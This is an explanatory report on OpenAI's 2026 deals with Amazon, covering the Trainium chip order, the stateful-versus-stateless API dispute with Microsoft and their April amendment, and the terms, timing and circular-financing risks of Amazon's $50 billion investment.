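This is easier for inference than for training. A company that serves a finished model can tune one design and use it for months. Researchers who train new models keep changing the design, and each change may need an operation that nobody has yet written for the chip. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) gives this as the reason Trainium used to be good for inference but poor for research. Programmers also had to add special commands to their training code, but Amazon has since made ordinary PyTorch code run on the chip.

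Staff at SemiAnalysis used Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks in the autumn of 2026. They liked the direction of the software but ran into several bugs, and judged it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". A month later, another SemiAnalysis article said the software was no longer a problem. That article was about inference, which probably explains most of the disagreement.

A customer of OpenAI's size can afford the move. A team of 200 engineers at $1 million each per year would cost $200 million, or 1.6% of the contract's annual average. A company that spends $50 million a year on computing could not justify the same team. Losing the time of its best engineers may matter more to OpenAI than the money, since they would otherwise be making its models faster on Nvidia's chips.

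### Amazon's price claims and outside tests

Jassy told investors in April that Trainium2 had about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 was 30% to 40% better again. At 30% more work per dollar, the same work costs 23% less, which is close to the 19% saving on 8-bit calculations that The Next Platform estimated from list prices.

Multiplying Jassy's two claims would give Trainium3 70% to 80% more work per dollar than the GPUs Amazon compared with Trainium2. Jassy did not name those GPUs, so the figure does not show how Trainium3 compares with a GB300.

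In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) measured how much inference each dollar of ownership cost buys on Trainium3 and other chips. They recorded real sessions of coding agents and replayed them on a Trainium3 server. A server can answer each user quickly or serve many users at once, so they compared the chips at a range of speeds. At every speed, Trainium3 delivered more inference per dollar than any other chip they tested except Vera Rubin. It did less well on the wait before the first token of an answer.

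This test is much better evidence than Amazon's own claims because it used a realistic task and SemiAnalysis publishes its benchmark code. However, AWS engineers, including Diamant, taught the testers how the chip works and helped validate the experiments, and the test covered inference but not training. The results also came out on 27 November 2026, nine months after OpenAI signed, so OpenAI must have relied on its own tests or on Amazon's figures.

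The test differs most from OpenAI's position on price, because Chen and colleagues measured the cost of owning the machines and OpenAI rents them. Amazon does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on its own chips, but it can keep that saving or pass it on. Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of investment a year and to add several percentage points to its operating margin compared with using other companies' chips for inference, so Amazon evidently plans to keep a good part of the saving.

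### Why OpenAI chose Trainium

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI needed capacity and Trainium was a cheap way to get it. Amazon wrote in February that the agreement "lowers the cost and improves the efficiency of producing intelligence at scale". More than half of the 2.1 million AI chips that Amazon received in the year to April were Trainium, so a customer that insisted on Nvidia would have been competing for less than half of the supply. The shortage continued through the year. In October, *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reported Jassy's statement that AWS had booked its capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027.

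OpenAI also had reason to depend less on Nvidia, because a customer that can run its models on two kinds of chip can bargain with both suppliers. OpenAI has its own chip, Jalapeño, which appears in the SemiAnalysis benchmark. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and the Rise of the Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes the Trainium order as part of a broader strategy of spreading work over several clouds.

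The other explanation is that Amazon wanted a large Trainium order in return for its money. The two companies announced the order and the investment on the same day, and Jassy mentioned both in one sentence, welcoming OpenAI's decision to "go big on our custom AI silicon" along with the chance to invest. The November deal, which came without an investment, covered only Nvidia chips. In its announcement, Amazon did not describe the order as a condition of the investment, but it made $35 billion of the $50 billion depend on conditions it did not name.

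Anthropic's case looks similar. In April 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest a further $5 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Anthropic secured up to five gigawatts of capacity on Trainium2, Trainium3, Trainium4 and later chips, and its spending also covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's CPU. When Amazon (2026) listed Trainium's customers in July, it credited only Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which it had invested in, with commitments of several gigawatts. The others were companies such as Uber and Pinterest and a number of start-ups.

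Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic already ran its models for paying users on Trainium2 and Trainium3, so it knew how the chips performed. It is unlikely to have committed to five gigawatts of a bad chip just to get $5 billion. Its order is good evidence that Trainium works at scale, and makes OpenAI's order easier to explain on commercial grounds.

The prices in the two contracts do not settle the matter. Dividing Anthropic's $100 billion by five gigawatts and ten years gives $2 billion per gigawatt-year, less than a third of OpenAI's maximum of $6.25 billion. But Anthropic promised to spend "more than" $100 billion for "up to" five gigawatts. If its capacity averaged 2.5 gigawatts over the ten years, its price would double to $4 billion. OpenAI would pay about the same if it spent roughly two thirds of its own $100 billion on Trainium.

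Both explanations can be true. Amazon's higher margin on Trainium would have let it offer OpenAI a lower price, an investment or both to win the order. In November OpenAI had wanted capacity immediately. By February it was planning for 2027 and later, which left time to adapt its software. The investment probably affected the size and timing of the order, but OpenAI would probably have tried Trainium at some point anyway.

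Demand for Trainium has since grown. Customers' commitments to Trainium and Graviton together rose more than twentyfold in the year to October 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call. Amazon also plans to start selling Trainium for use outside AWS in late 2027. If other large buyers order it without receiving an investment from Amazon, OpenAI's choice of the chip will look more like an ordinary purchase.

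### When OpenAI will use the chips

Under the timetable Amazon gave in April, OpenAI would not yet have begun using Trainium at large scale in December 2026. The first chips will probably be Trainium3, since Garman expects Trainium4 UltraServers to enter production only in the second half of 2027. OpenAI may have begun testing and adapting its software well before large-scale use begins.

Amazon sells OpenAI's models on Bedrock, but they may not run on Trainium yet. Although Jassy said in April that Bedrock does most of its inference on the chip, OpenAI's models could be among those that still use GPUs. In October Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since July, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI had ordered more Trainium.

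Amazon said it expects the chips' work to include supporting Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that manage teams of AI agents, and the Stateful Runtime Environment, a service on Bedrock in which OpenAI's models keep memory and context between requests. When the two companies announced these plans in February, Microsoft still held exclusive rights to host OpenAI's API.

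## The conflict with Microsoft's rights, February to April 2026

Since October 2025 OpenAI had been free to rent as many of Amazon's computers as it liked, but Microsoft's rights still limited what OpenAI could sell. Because OpenAI's API had to run on Azure, AWS could not offer OpenAI's main models on Bedrock alongside those of Anthropic and other developers.

AWS customers could still use OpenAI's models without Bedrock. AWS's Matt Garman told Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, that many start-ups ran their ordinary software on AWS and called OpenAI's API for AI. A bank might find that harder, because its data would leave the AWS systems that its security staff had already approved. Money spent on OpenAI's API also didn't count toward a customer's spending commitment to AWS.

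OpenAI and Amazon tried to use the exception OpenAI had gained in October for products that were not "API products". The two products OpenAI promised AWS in February depended on how broadly this exception applied.

### Frontier and the Stateful Runtime Environment

On 5 February, three weeks before the Amazon deal, OpenAI released Frontier, its platform for managing teams of AI agents, to a limited set of customers (OpenAI, 2026). Frontier connects to a company's customer records, data stores and internal software so that all the agents work from the same information. Each agent has its own identity and permissions. HP, Uber and the insurer State Farm were among the first users. In one of OpenAI's examples, agents investigate failed hardware tests by reading logs, documents and code, and find the likely cause in a few minutes, a task that took engineers about four hours.

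AWS became Frontier's "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider". OpenAI would still sell Frontier directly, but AWS would be the only cloud company to resell it, which seemed to exclude even Microsoft. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Secures AWS Distribution for Frontier Platform in $110B Multi-Cloud Deal* (2026), customers who bought Frontier from OpenAI would use models on Azure, while those who bought it through AWS would use models on Bedrock. The arrangement was confusing enough that VentureBeat had to correct its article ten days later because of an error about where customers could get these services.

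The Stateful Runtime Environment was for developers who wanted to build their own agents on Bedrock. OpenAI and Amazon were developing it together and expected to launch it within a few months. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists the extra work that long tasks create for developers, who have to decide where to store the agent's progress, how to handle errors and how to resume a task after a break. The new service would take over that work.

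### One request, two kinds of service

Suppose a shop's support agent receives this request on Tuesday: "Refund order 4417, the lamp arrived broken." The agent looks up the order and finds that the lamp cost $340. The shop's rules require a manager's approval for refunds above $200, so the agent asks for it. On Thursday the manager replies "Approved".

A stateless service handles each request to a model separately, so it could not interpret the word "Approved" on its own. The shop's own software has to keep Tuesday's exchange and send it all again with the manager's reply. A stateful service keeps memory and context between requests, so the shop's software sends only the reply and a label for the case. The service then finds the history, checks that the agent has permission to pay out $340 and issues the refund.

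| | Stateless API | Stateful service |
|---|---|---|
| What the shop's software sends on Thursday | The order, the rule, Tuesday's messages and "Approved" | "Approved" and a label for the case |
| Who stores the history | The shop | The service |
| What the model reads | The order, the rule, Tuesday's messages and "Approved" | The order, the rule, Tuesday's messages and "Approved" |

The legal trouble arose because the model reads the same text in both cases. Its parameters do not change between uses. Its "memory" is a database record that the service gives it again at each step, perhaps in shortened form. A stateful service of this kind is a stateless model with storage and other software around it.

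If Microsoft's rights covered every request to a model, the new service would need Azure at each step. If they covered only the product the customer bought, OpenAI could argue that it was selling something different from its API. Even then, that distinction would have been hard to enforce, because a developer could open a new case for every question and never return to it. AWS would then in effect be selling the plain API.

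### The arguments on each side

On 27 February, the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the terms they had announced in October had not changed and that Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs (Microsoft, 2026). Any stateless calls that resulted from OpenAI's work with Amazon would also run on Azure, they said, and Frontier would "continue to be hosted on Azure". In October the companies had written only of "API products", without the word "stateless".

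Both sides could find support in this statement. Microsoft had accepted the narrower word and agreed that its contracts "always contemplated" collaborations like the one with Amazon. But OpenAI had agreed that stateless calls arising from that collaboration belonged on Azure. If an agent makes such a call at every step, that concession could cover the whole service.

On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. According to *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (Tanna, 2026), Microsoft executives thought the plan was not feasible and would violate the spirit of the agreement, if not the letter. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper that Microsoft would sue if the agreement was breached. The companies were negotiating to avoid a lawsuit before Frontier's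 launch.

TechSpot gives more of the argument from the same report. OpenAI held that Microsoft's exclusivity applied only to stateless access, and that OpenAI could build products with other companies as long as it did not offer them primarily as APIs. Microsoft answered that nobody could build a working system of this size without stateless calls underneath. These accounts rely on unnamed sources. Microsoft said more mildly in public that it was confident OpenAI understood its legal obligations, but it did not deny that a lawsuit was possible.

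Microsoft was probably right about the technology, but that did not settle what its rights covered, and the full contract is not public. Going by the published wording, OpenAI's case had a different weakness for each product. The Stateful Runtime Environment fitted the February statement because it was not a stateless API, but developers would build their own applications on it, so it looked a lot like an "API product" in the October sense. Frontier was less like an API because it was a complete platform, though OpenAI had just agreed to keep it on Azure and would have had to argue that this applied only to the version it sold directly.

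In Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group accused OpenAI of exploiting a "loophole", but also considered the case where Frontier only organizes the work and sends each request to a model on Azure. That design might have satisfied everyone, since Microsoft would earn money from the use. But Amazon clearly wanted more: it had announced that OpenAI's two gigawatts of Trainium would support both products, which makes little sense if the models ran on Azure.

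Microsoft would still have earned money from Frontier sales on AWS, because its share of OpenAI's revenue included sales through other clouds. CNBC put that share at 20%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). But Microsoft stood to lose the income from running the models and a good reason for customers to choose Azure.

OpenAI also had a commercial complaint. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote to staff on 12 April that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational" but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which for many of them was Bedrock. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) also quotes her calling demand through AWS "frankly staggering". A sales chief's message to her own staff is weak evidence of how large that demand was. Her complaint is more convincing,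 because Ben Thompson of Stratechery had noted for some time that many businesses wanted models on the cloud they already used, and that this helped Anthropic.

Exclusivity had helped Microsoft, though, because some customers changed clouds to get OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) describes Amazon watching that business go to Microsoft for three years.

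### The amendment of 27 April 2026

On Friday 24 April, three days before Microsoft's limits ended, OpenAI and Amazon were still presenting their plans as within those limits. Altman and Garman gave Thompson an interview that day, for later publication, about a service called Bedrock Managed Agents. Thompson said he did not think AWS was allowed to offer OpenAI's models on their own, and Altman broadly accepted his description of the service. Altman also agreed that the service was distinct from the API on Azure, though he may already have known that the distinction would soon stop mattering. When Thompson heard on Sunday that Microsoft was about to make an announcement, he wondered if it would be a lawsuit.

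On Monday Microsoft and OpenAI announced an amended agreement instead.

| Subject | Before | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales through other clouds | API products only on Azure, with a few exceptions | All products on any cloud |
| Order of release | No published rule | Azure first, with an exception |
| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI or through 2030 | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
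| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from OpenAI products sold on Azure | None |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |

The term allowing OpenAI to sell its products through any cloud ended the dispute, because OpenAI no longer had to show that a product was stateful or something other than an API. Google and other cloud companies could now sell OpenAI's products on the same basis as Amazon.

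Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", and OpenAI's products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, this lets OpenAI launch elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support the product. Foley reads it as unable or unwilling, which makes more sense because a company that cannot support a product has no choice to make.

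The companies did not announce a minimum head start for Azure, so it could be very short. It is also unclear how the rule applies to Bedrock Managed Agents, which Altman said OpenAI was doing exclusively with Amazon. The exception may cover the service because it uses Amazon's own software. The companies may also regard it as an Amazon product.

Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products, but the license is no longer exclusive. This may have removed another obstacle for Amazon. OpenAI had also agreed in February to help develop customized models for Amazon's customer-facing applications, and Microsoft might have objected to that under an exclusive license. Microsoft gave up less than five years of exclusivity, which by its own account in October 2025 would have ended after 2030 anyway.

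Microsoft and OpenAI had been paying each other, and Microsoft's payments were a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products on Azure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents the end of these payments by Microsoft as what Microsoft received for giving up its exclusivity.

The companies did not publish the cap on OpenAI's revenue-share payments. The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the arrangement, reported that it was $38 billion (Reuters, *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). OpenAI's first AWS contract was for the same amount, but the two have no apparent connection. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, if all its revenue counts.

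*OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, in Business Chief, estimates that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. Without the cap, OpenAI would have paid about $135 billion, which implies revenue of about $675 billion over the period. The saving depends on that very optimistic forecast, and the cap would save OpenAI nothing if its revenue were less than $190 billion.

The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. Under the October terms, they would have ended once the expert panel verified AGI, though OpenAI would have had longer to pay what it owed. Microsoft no longer risks losing this income to an early declaration of AGI, and OpenAI has lost a financial reason to make one.

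### Why both companies agreed

Microsoft's exclusivity had made Azure more attractive, but Microsoft also owned more than a quarter of OpenAI. Thompson argues that the exclusivity had begun to damage that investment by keeping OpenAI away from customers who then chose Anthropic. The size of the stake makes this plausible. InfoQ reports that investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion in February, before their new investment. If Microsoft still held about 27%, its stake was worth about $197 billion, and a 5% rise in OpenAI's value would add almost $10 billion. A lawsuit would have put that stake at risk while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

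Microsoft also needed OpenAI less than before. It had released several of its own models earlier in April, and David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, saw the amendment as part of Microsoft's move to reduce its exposure to OpenAI and work with Anthropic. According to *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal* (Malik, 2026), Nadella was content with the result. Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's models for six more years without paying royalties.

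OpenAI gave up its income from Microsoft's sales and accepted that Azure would come first. In return, it could sell to AWS's customers without the threat of a lawsuit and tell future shareholders the most it would owe Microsoft under the revenue share. The companies did not say how much Microsoft had been paying, so outsiders cannot work out which company gained more financially. OpenAI gained more freedom, and it had more urgent reasons to settle. It had already committed to buy $138 billion of computing from AWS, some of it to serve AWS customers, and Amazon had yet to make most of its investment.

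### OpenAI's models arrive on Bedrock

Jassy wrote on the day of the amendment that OpenAI's models would reach Bedrock within weeks. AWS opened a limited preview the next day, 28 April. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) describes it as the first time AWS customers could use OpenAI's most advanced models through Bedrock. Until then, the only OpenAI models on Bedrock had been open-weight ones.

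The preview had three parts:

- **OpenAI's models.** OpenAI (2026) included GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, which was about a week old. Malik reported a day later that AWS had GPT-5.4 and was still waiting for GPT-5.5, so the newer model may have reached customers slightly later.
- **Codex**, OpenAI's coding agent, which more than four million people were using every week. Developers could now run it with models on Bedrock.
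- **Bedrock Managed Agents**, which combines OpenAI's models with the software that OpenAI uses to run agents and with Amazon's own tools for agents. Each agent has its own identity, keeps memory between sessions and logs what it does.

Bedrock Managed Agents seems to be the Stateful Runtime Environment under a new name. Its functions match those the companies described in February, and Altman still used the old name in the interview. Garman said the service would run on both Trainium and GPUs, with Trainium's share growing over time. The preview did not include Frontier.

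Customers could count their spending on OpenAI's models and Codex toward their existing AWS commitments. Suppose a company has committed to spend $10 million a year with AWS but needs only $8 million of ordinary cloud services. It can spend the remaining $2 million on OpenAI's models, whereas buying them on Azure would cost an extra $2 million. At the launch, Dresser said that building with OpenAI's technology on AWS was now "as easy as a click of a button", according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026).

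Much of the work must have been done before the amendment, because AWS opened the preview so quickly. Bedrock Managed Agents needed OpenAI's models to run inside Bedrock, and once they did, AWS could also sell access to the models on their own. This supports Microsoft's argument that the stateful service relied on stateless calls, although by then the companies no longer had a reason to argue about it. AWS opened the models and Codex to more customers in June, according to Amazon (2026).

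## Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI

Microsoft's agreement in April to let OpenAI sell through any cloud seems to have released most of Amazon's investment as well. In February, Amazon had promised OpenAI $50 billion, with only $15 billion due on a fixed date, 31 March. The other $35 billion was conditional, and the commitment to pay it ran until the end of 2028. Amazon had paid all of it by the end of July 2026.

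### The equity commitment letter

The terms for the $35 billion are in Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter agreement it filed with US regulators on the day of the deal. An Amazon subsidiary agreed to buy 50.9 million OpenAI shares, on top of the 21.8 million it was buying with the first $15 billion. Both purchases work out to about $687.69 a share. Amazon guaranteed the subsidiary's payments.

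The shares are Series C preferred stock, whose holders usually get their money back before holders of common (ordinary) stock if a company is sold or closes. If OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, the shares convert to common stock, and Amazon expects a customary period during which it can't sell them, according to *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体. If Amazon had bought after a listing, it would have received common stock at the same effective price.

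Amazon could buy the remaining shares by choice, and two events could force it to.

| Event | What Amazon buys | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon decides to buy | Any part of the remaining shares | On the sixth business day after it notifies OpenAI, with a possible delay for regulators |
| A "Mandatory Funding Event" | All remaining shares | Five business days after OpenAI notifies Amazon |
| OpenAI prepares to list in the United States | All remaining shares | Four weeks after OpenAI notifies Amazon, or five business days after it files its listing documents publicly, whichever is later |

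OpenAI's confidential filing in June 2026 only allowed the company to notify Amazon of a listing and did not make the money due. Amazon would still have had until after the public filing to pay.

Amazon redacted the definition of the Mandatory Funding Event. The summary it filed with the letter, *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), refers only to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones". *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI milestone* recounts that, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. GeekWire took a remark by Altman as a sign that AGI was not the milestone: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, so his remark does not rule out a payment that falls due at AGI.

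The letter gave Amazon an option as well as an obligation. Until OpenAI listed, Amazon could buy at $687.69 a share whenever it liked. If OpenAI's value had risen by half, Amazon could have bought $52.5 billion of shares for $35 billion. If the value had fallen, Amazon could have waited to see whether either event would force it to buy. Amazon also had some protection before it bought, because its unbought shares would get the same adjustment as Series C holders if OpenAI later sold stock cheaply enough to trigger one. An investor with an option like this usually has good reason to wait, so it is odd that Amazon paid so soon.

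### How the money depended on the commercial contracts

On the day of the deal, the two companies also signed a cloud contract, under which OpenAI buys computing, and a joint collaboration agreement, under which OpenAI's models power services for Amazon and its cloud customers. Amazon's obligation to invest any unpaid part of the $35 billion would end if the collaboration agreement ended. As GeekWire concluded, this contractually links the investment to the cloud partnership, but the link is to the agreement to offer OpenAI's models, not to OpenAI's purchase of $138 billion of computing.

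Any direct link to the computing contract would be in the text that Amazon redacted. Amazon's duty to pay depended on two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements", and it redacted both. It also redacted the definition of "Material Breach", a term that appears in none of the visible clauses, so a hidden one presumably uses it. The most likely reading is that Amazon could refuse to pay if OpenAI seriously breached its commercial contracts, which would be a fairly ordinary protection. A requirement that OpenAI first spend a certain amount at AWS would be a much stronger link, but the visible text neither suggests nor excludes one.

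Amazon also hid the meaning of a "Specified Event", but the surrounding clauses give some idea of it. OpenAI had to report the event within two business days of its senior management finding out, and Amazon could apparently put off paying while it lasted. If the event began before a listing and had not ended 12 months afterwards, the commitment lapsed. A lawsuit by Microsoft over the Amazon partnership would fit this description well, and would explain why the April amendment mattered to Amazon's investment. This is only a guess, because a government investigation would also fit.

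The other conditions were more routine. OpenAI could not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself, and regulators had to approve the purchase where the law required it. Amazon could waive any of its conditions. Either company could ask a court to force the other to complete the sale. Damages could not normally exceed the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid.

Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic explicitly links funding to computing capacity. In its report for the first quarter, Amazon (2026) disclosed a facility of up to $20 billion for Anthropic, in addition to the $5 billion it had just invested. None of the $20 billion was available at the start. Anthropic may draw more of it as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of capacity, which is also when Anthropic has to start paying for that capacity. In return, Amazon receives notes that convert into shares, or common stock once Anthropic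 has listed. OpenAI's letter has no visible clause of this kind, nor one specifying how OpenAI must spend the proceeds.

### Why Amazon paid early

Amazon paid the first $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It paid another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's filing of 31 July. OpenAI had not gone public when Amazon completed the investment.

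The Financial Times put Amazon's stake at about 5% and OpenAI's value at about $852 billion, according to 张 in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Those figures do not quite match, because $50 billion is 5.9% of $852 billion. The newspaper may have rounded down, or its percentage may account for shares OpenAI has promised to employees and others. Amazon declined to comment on the size of the stake.

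Amazon chose to pay even though, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had neither gone public nor reached the other milestone, which the newspaper described as a major technical breakthrough in AI. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract in April. This makes sense, since Amazon was partly paying for the chance to sell OpenAI's models, and until April a lawsuit could have taken that chance away.

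The timing of the payments supports this account but does not prove it. Amazon bought some of the remaining shares in the second quarter and the rest later, whereas a Mandatory Funding Event would have obliged it to buy them all at once. The letter plainly allowed Amazon to buy in parts when it bought by choice. However, the letter also allowed partial purchases if regulators had cleared only some of the shares, and Amazon redacted a few words at the end of the clause on mandatory funding.

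The investment was early relative to the letter, which ran until the end of 2028, but Amazon had evidently expected to pay in 2026. On the day of the deal, it wrote that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Amazon also had less to gain from waiting once OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, because a listing would soon have forced Amazon to buy at the same price.

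Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) notes that Amazon did not identify any milestone that released the money in its July filing. Amazon also did not explain why it paid in two parts or say whether OpenAI gave anything in return for getting the money sooner. The Financial Times account is the best explanation available, but it relies on unnamed sources.

### Following the money back to AWS

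In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that buys the supplier's products. Amazon's deal with OpenAI fits that definition. Whether it is a problem depends on how much of OpenAI's spending Amazon is in effect paying for, and on what Amazon's shares in OpenAI turn out to be worth.

Cloud companies had been making such deals for several years by 2026, and the main change was that the sums had become much larger. Microsoft expected its first investment in OpenAI, in 2019, to bring in Azure revenue. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff study, from January 2025, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff were mainly concerned with competition and less with the risk to investors.

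Amazon's $50 billion investment equals 36% of the $138 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend at AWS under two contracts. If payments are spread evenly, the contracts cost OpenAI about $17.9 billion a year while both run, so the investment would cover roughly 2.8 years of payments.

OpenAI's actual payments will be uneven, mainly because Amazon expects OpenAI's use of Trainium to start growing only in 2027. The illustrative schedule below spreads the November contract evenly and starts the expansion slowly, reaching $17 billion a year from 2029 to 2033 so that the total comes to $100 billion.

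| Year | November 2025 contract | February 2026 expansion | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $5.4 billion | $0 | $5.4 billion |
| 2027 | $5.4 billion | $5 billion | $15.8 billion |
| 2028 | $5.4 billion | $10 billion | $31.2 billion |
| 2029 | $5.4 billion | $17 billion | $53.6 billion |

On this schedule, Amazon's $50 billion would last almost four years, until late 2029. A slow start makes the deal look more circular in the early years, when Amazon's money could cover every payment to AWS, and less circular later. OpenAI also gets money from its customers and other investors, so nobody can trace particular dollars from Amazon to OpenAI and back.

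In the third quarter of 2026, AWS made $17.8 billion of operating income on $46 billion of sales, a margin of about 39%. If OpenAI spent all $50 billion of Amazon's investment on AWS computing at that margin, Amazon would report $19.5 billion of operating income and spend the other $30.5 billion on chips, buildings, power and staff. Amazon would get its $50 billion back as revenue and keep its shares, so in effect it would have bought about 5% of OpenAI with computing that cost $30.5 billion to supply.

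If the shares hold their value, that is a very good trade for Amazon. If they become worthless, Amazon loses $30.5 billion, which is the $50 billion it invested minus the $19.5 billion it earned on the computing. AWS probably earns less than its average margin on OpenAI, which must get a large discount. At a 20% margin, the computing would cost Amazon $40 billion to provide, and it could lose that much.

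Amazon's profit can be illusory even if the computing revenue is real, because Amazon would report the profit each year and learn only later whether its OpenAI shares were worth what it paid.

### What worries the critics

The simplest criticism is that Amazon funded demand for its own services. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, describes the investment as a move "to trade capital for AI compute demand and cloud growth". The expansion added $100 billion to the orders that AWS can show investors, and the same announcement included Amazon's promise to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. An investor who values AWS by its orders might therefore pay for growth that Amazon partly funded.

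A more serious problem is that if OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and, unlike an ordinary supplier, $50 billion of that customer's stock at the same time. It would also be left with the machines it had installed for OpenAI. Amazon wrote in its first-quarter report that its greatest possible loss on investments such as OpenAI was generally limited to their value in its accounts plus any further money it had promised. That is correct for the shares, but it leaves out the computing contract and the equipment.

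Amazon could absorb such a loss, though not easily. Its net income in the third quarter was $20.7 billion, so writing off the whole stake would erase about seven months of profit at that rate. Amazon reported in October that its free cash flow over the twelve months to September was minus $42.4 billion, mainly because of spending on AI. That figure excludes share purchases such as the OpenAI investment, and the two together used about $92 billion of cash. However, Amazon held $143 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March.

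Money also circulates through Nvidia, which invested $30 billion in OpenAI in the same funding round. OpenAI rents Nvidia's chips from AWS, which buys them from Nvidia. Trouble at OpenAI would therefore hurt both Amazon, as a shareholder and cloud provider, and Nvidia, as a shareholder and chip supplier.

Critics also point to valuation gains. When an AI developer sells new shares at a higher price, accounting rules let earlier investors raise the value of their own shares and report the increase as income. Amazon did this with Anthropic and reported gains of about $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, mostly for the same reason, its non-operating income reached $53.4 billion and made up most of its profit before tax. If cloud deals help a developer raise money at a higher price, a cloud provider that has invested in the developer gains from both the sales and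 its shares.

This criticism is much stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. At the end of March, Amazon valued its shares in private companies of this type at $48.1 billion, including $32 billion in Anthropic. That left $16.1 billion for OpenAI and everything else, so Amazon was carrying its $15 billion of OpenAI stock at about cost. The $852 billion valuation does not imply a gain either, because investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the round, and the $122 billion difference is close to what the round raised. A listing well above $687.69 a share would change this, because every 10% rise would be worth about $5 billion to Amazon.

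The Bank of England worries that the financial ties created by all such deals, taken together, would spread trouble from one company to others. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The Bank estimated the total potential exposure of six large technology companies, including Amazon, at just over $4 trillion. That figure is the sum of their existing debts and their promises to pay in the future, such as leases, guarantees and equipment orders, and is not a forecast of losses.

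Debt makes this more dangerous because a lender, unlike a shareholder, cannot just accept a lower share price and wait. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expected the large cloud companies' AI-related bond sales to more than double in 2026 and exceed $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had warned that closer links among AI companies and with lenders could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans. Amazon's stake in OpenAI is equity, which is safer for the financial system than a loan because if OpenAI's value falls, Amazon takes the loss and OpenAI does not default. But Amazon also borrows, and it sold €14.5 billion of bonds in March 2026, the month its first payment to OpenAI was due.

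### What the defenders can answer

SoftBank and Nvidia each invested $30 billion in the same round, at the same $730 billion valuation as Amazon, and Verdict reports that further commitments took the round past its original goal of $110 billion. If Amazon had overpaid for its shares to win a cloud contract, these investors would have overpaid too, without getting the contract.

The argument is weaker than it looks because $80 billion of the first $110 billion came from companies that sell to OpenAI directly or indirectly, including Nvidia, which also benefits when OpenAI buys more computing. SoftBank had led an earlier financing and had a stake to protect. The later investors are better evidence, but they supplied only about a tenth of the money, and a small investor may accept a price that larger ones have already set.

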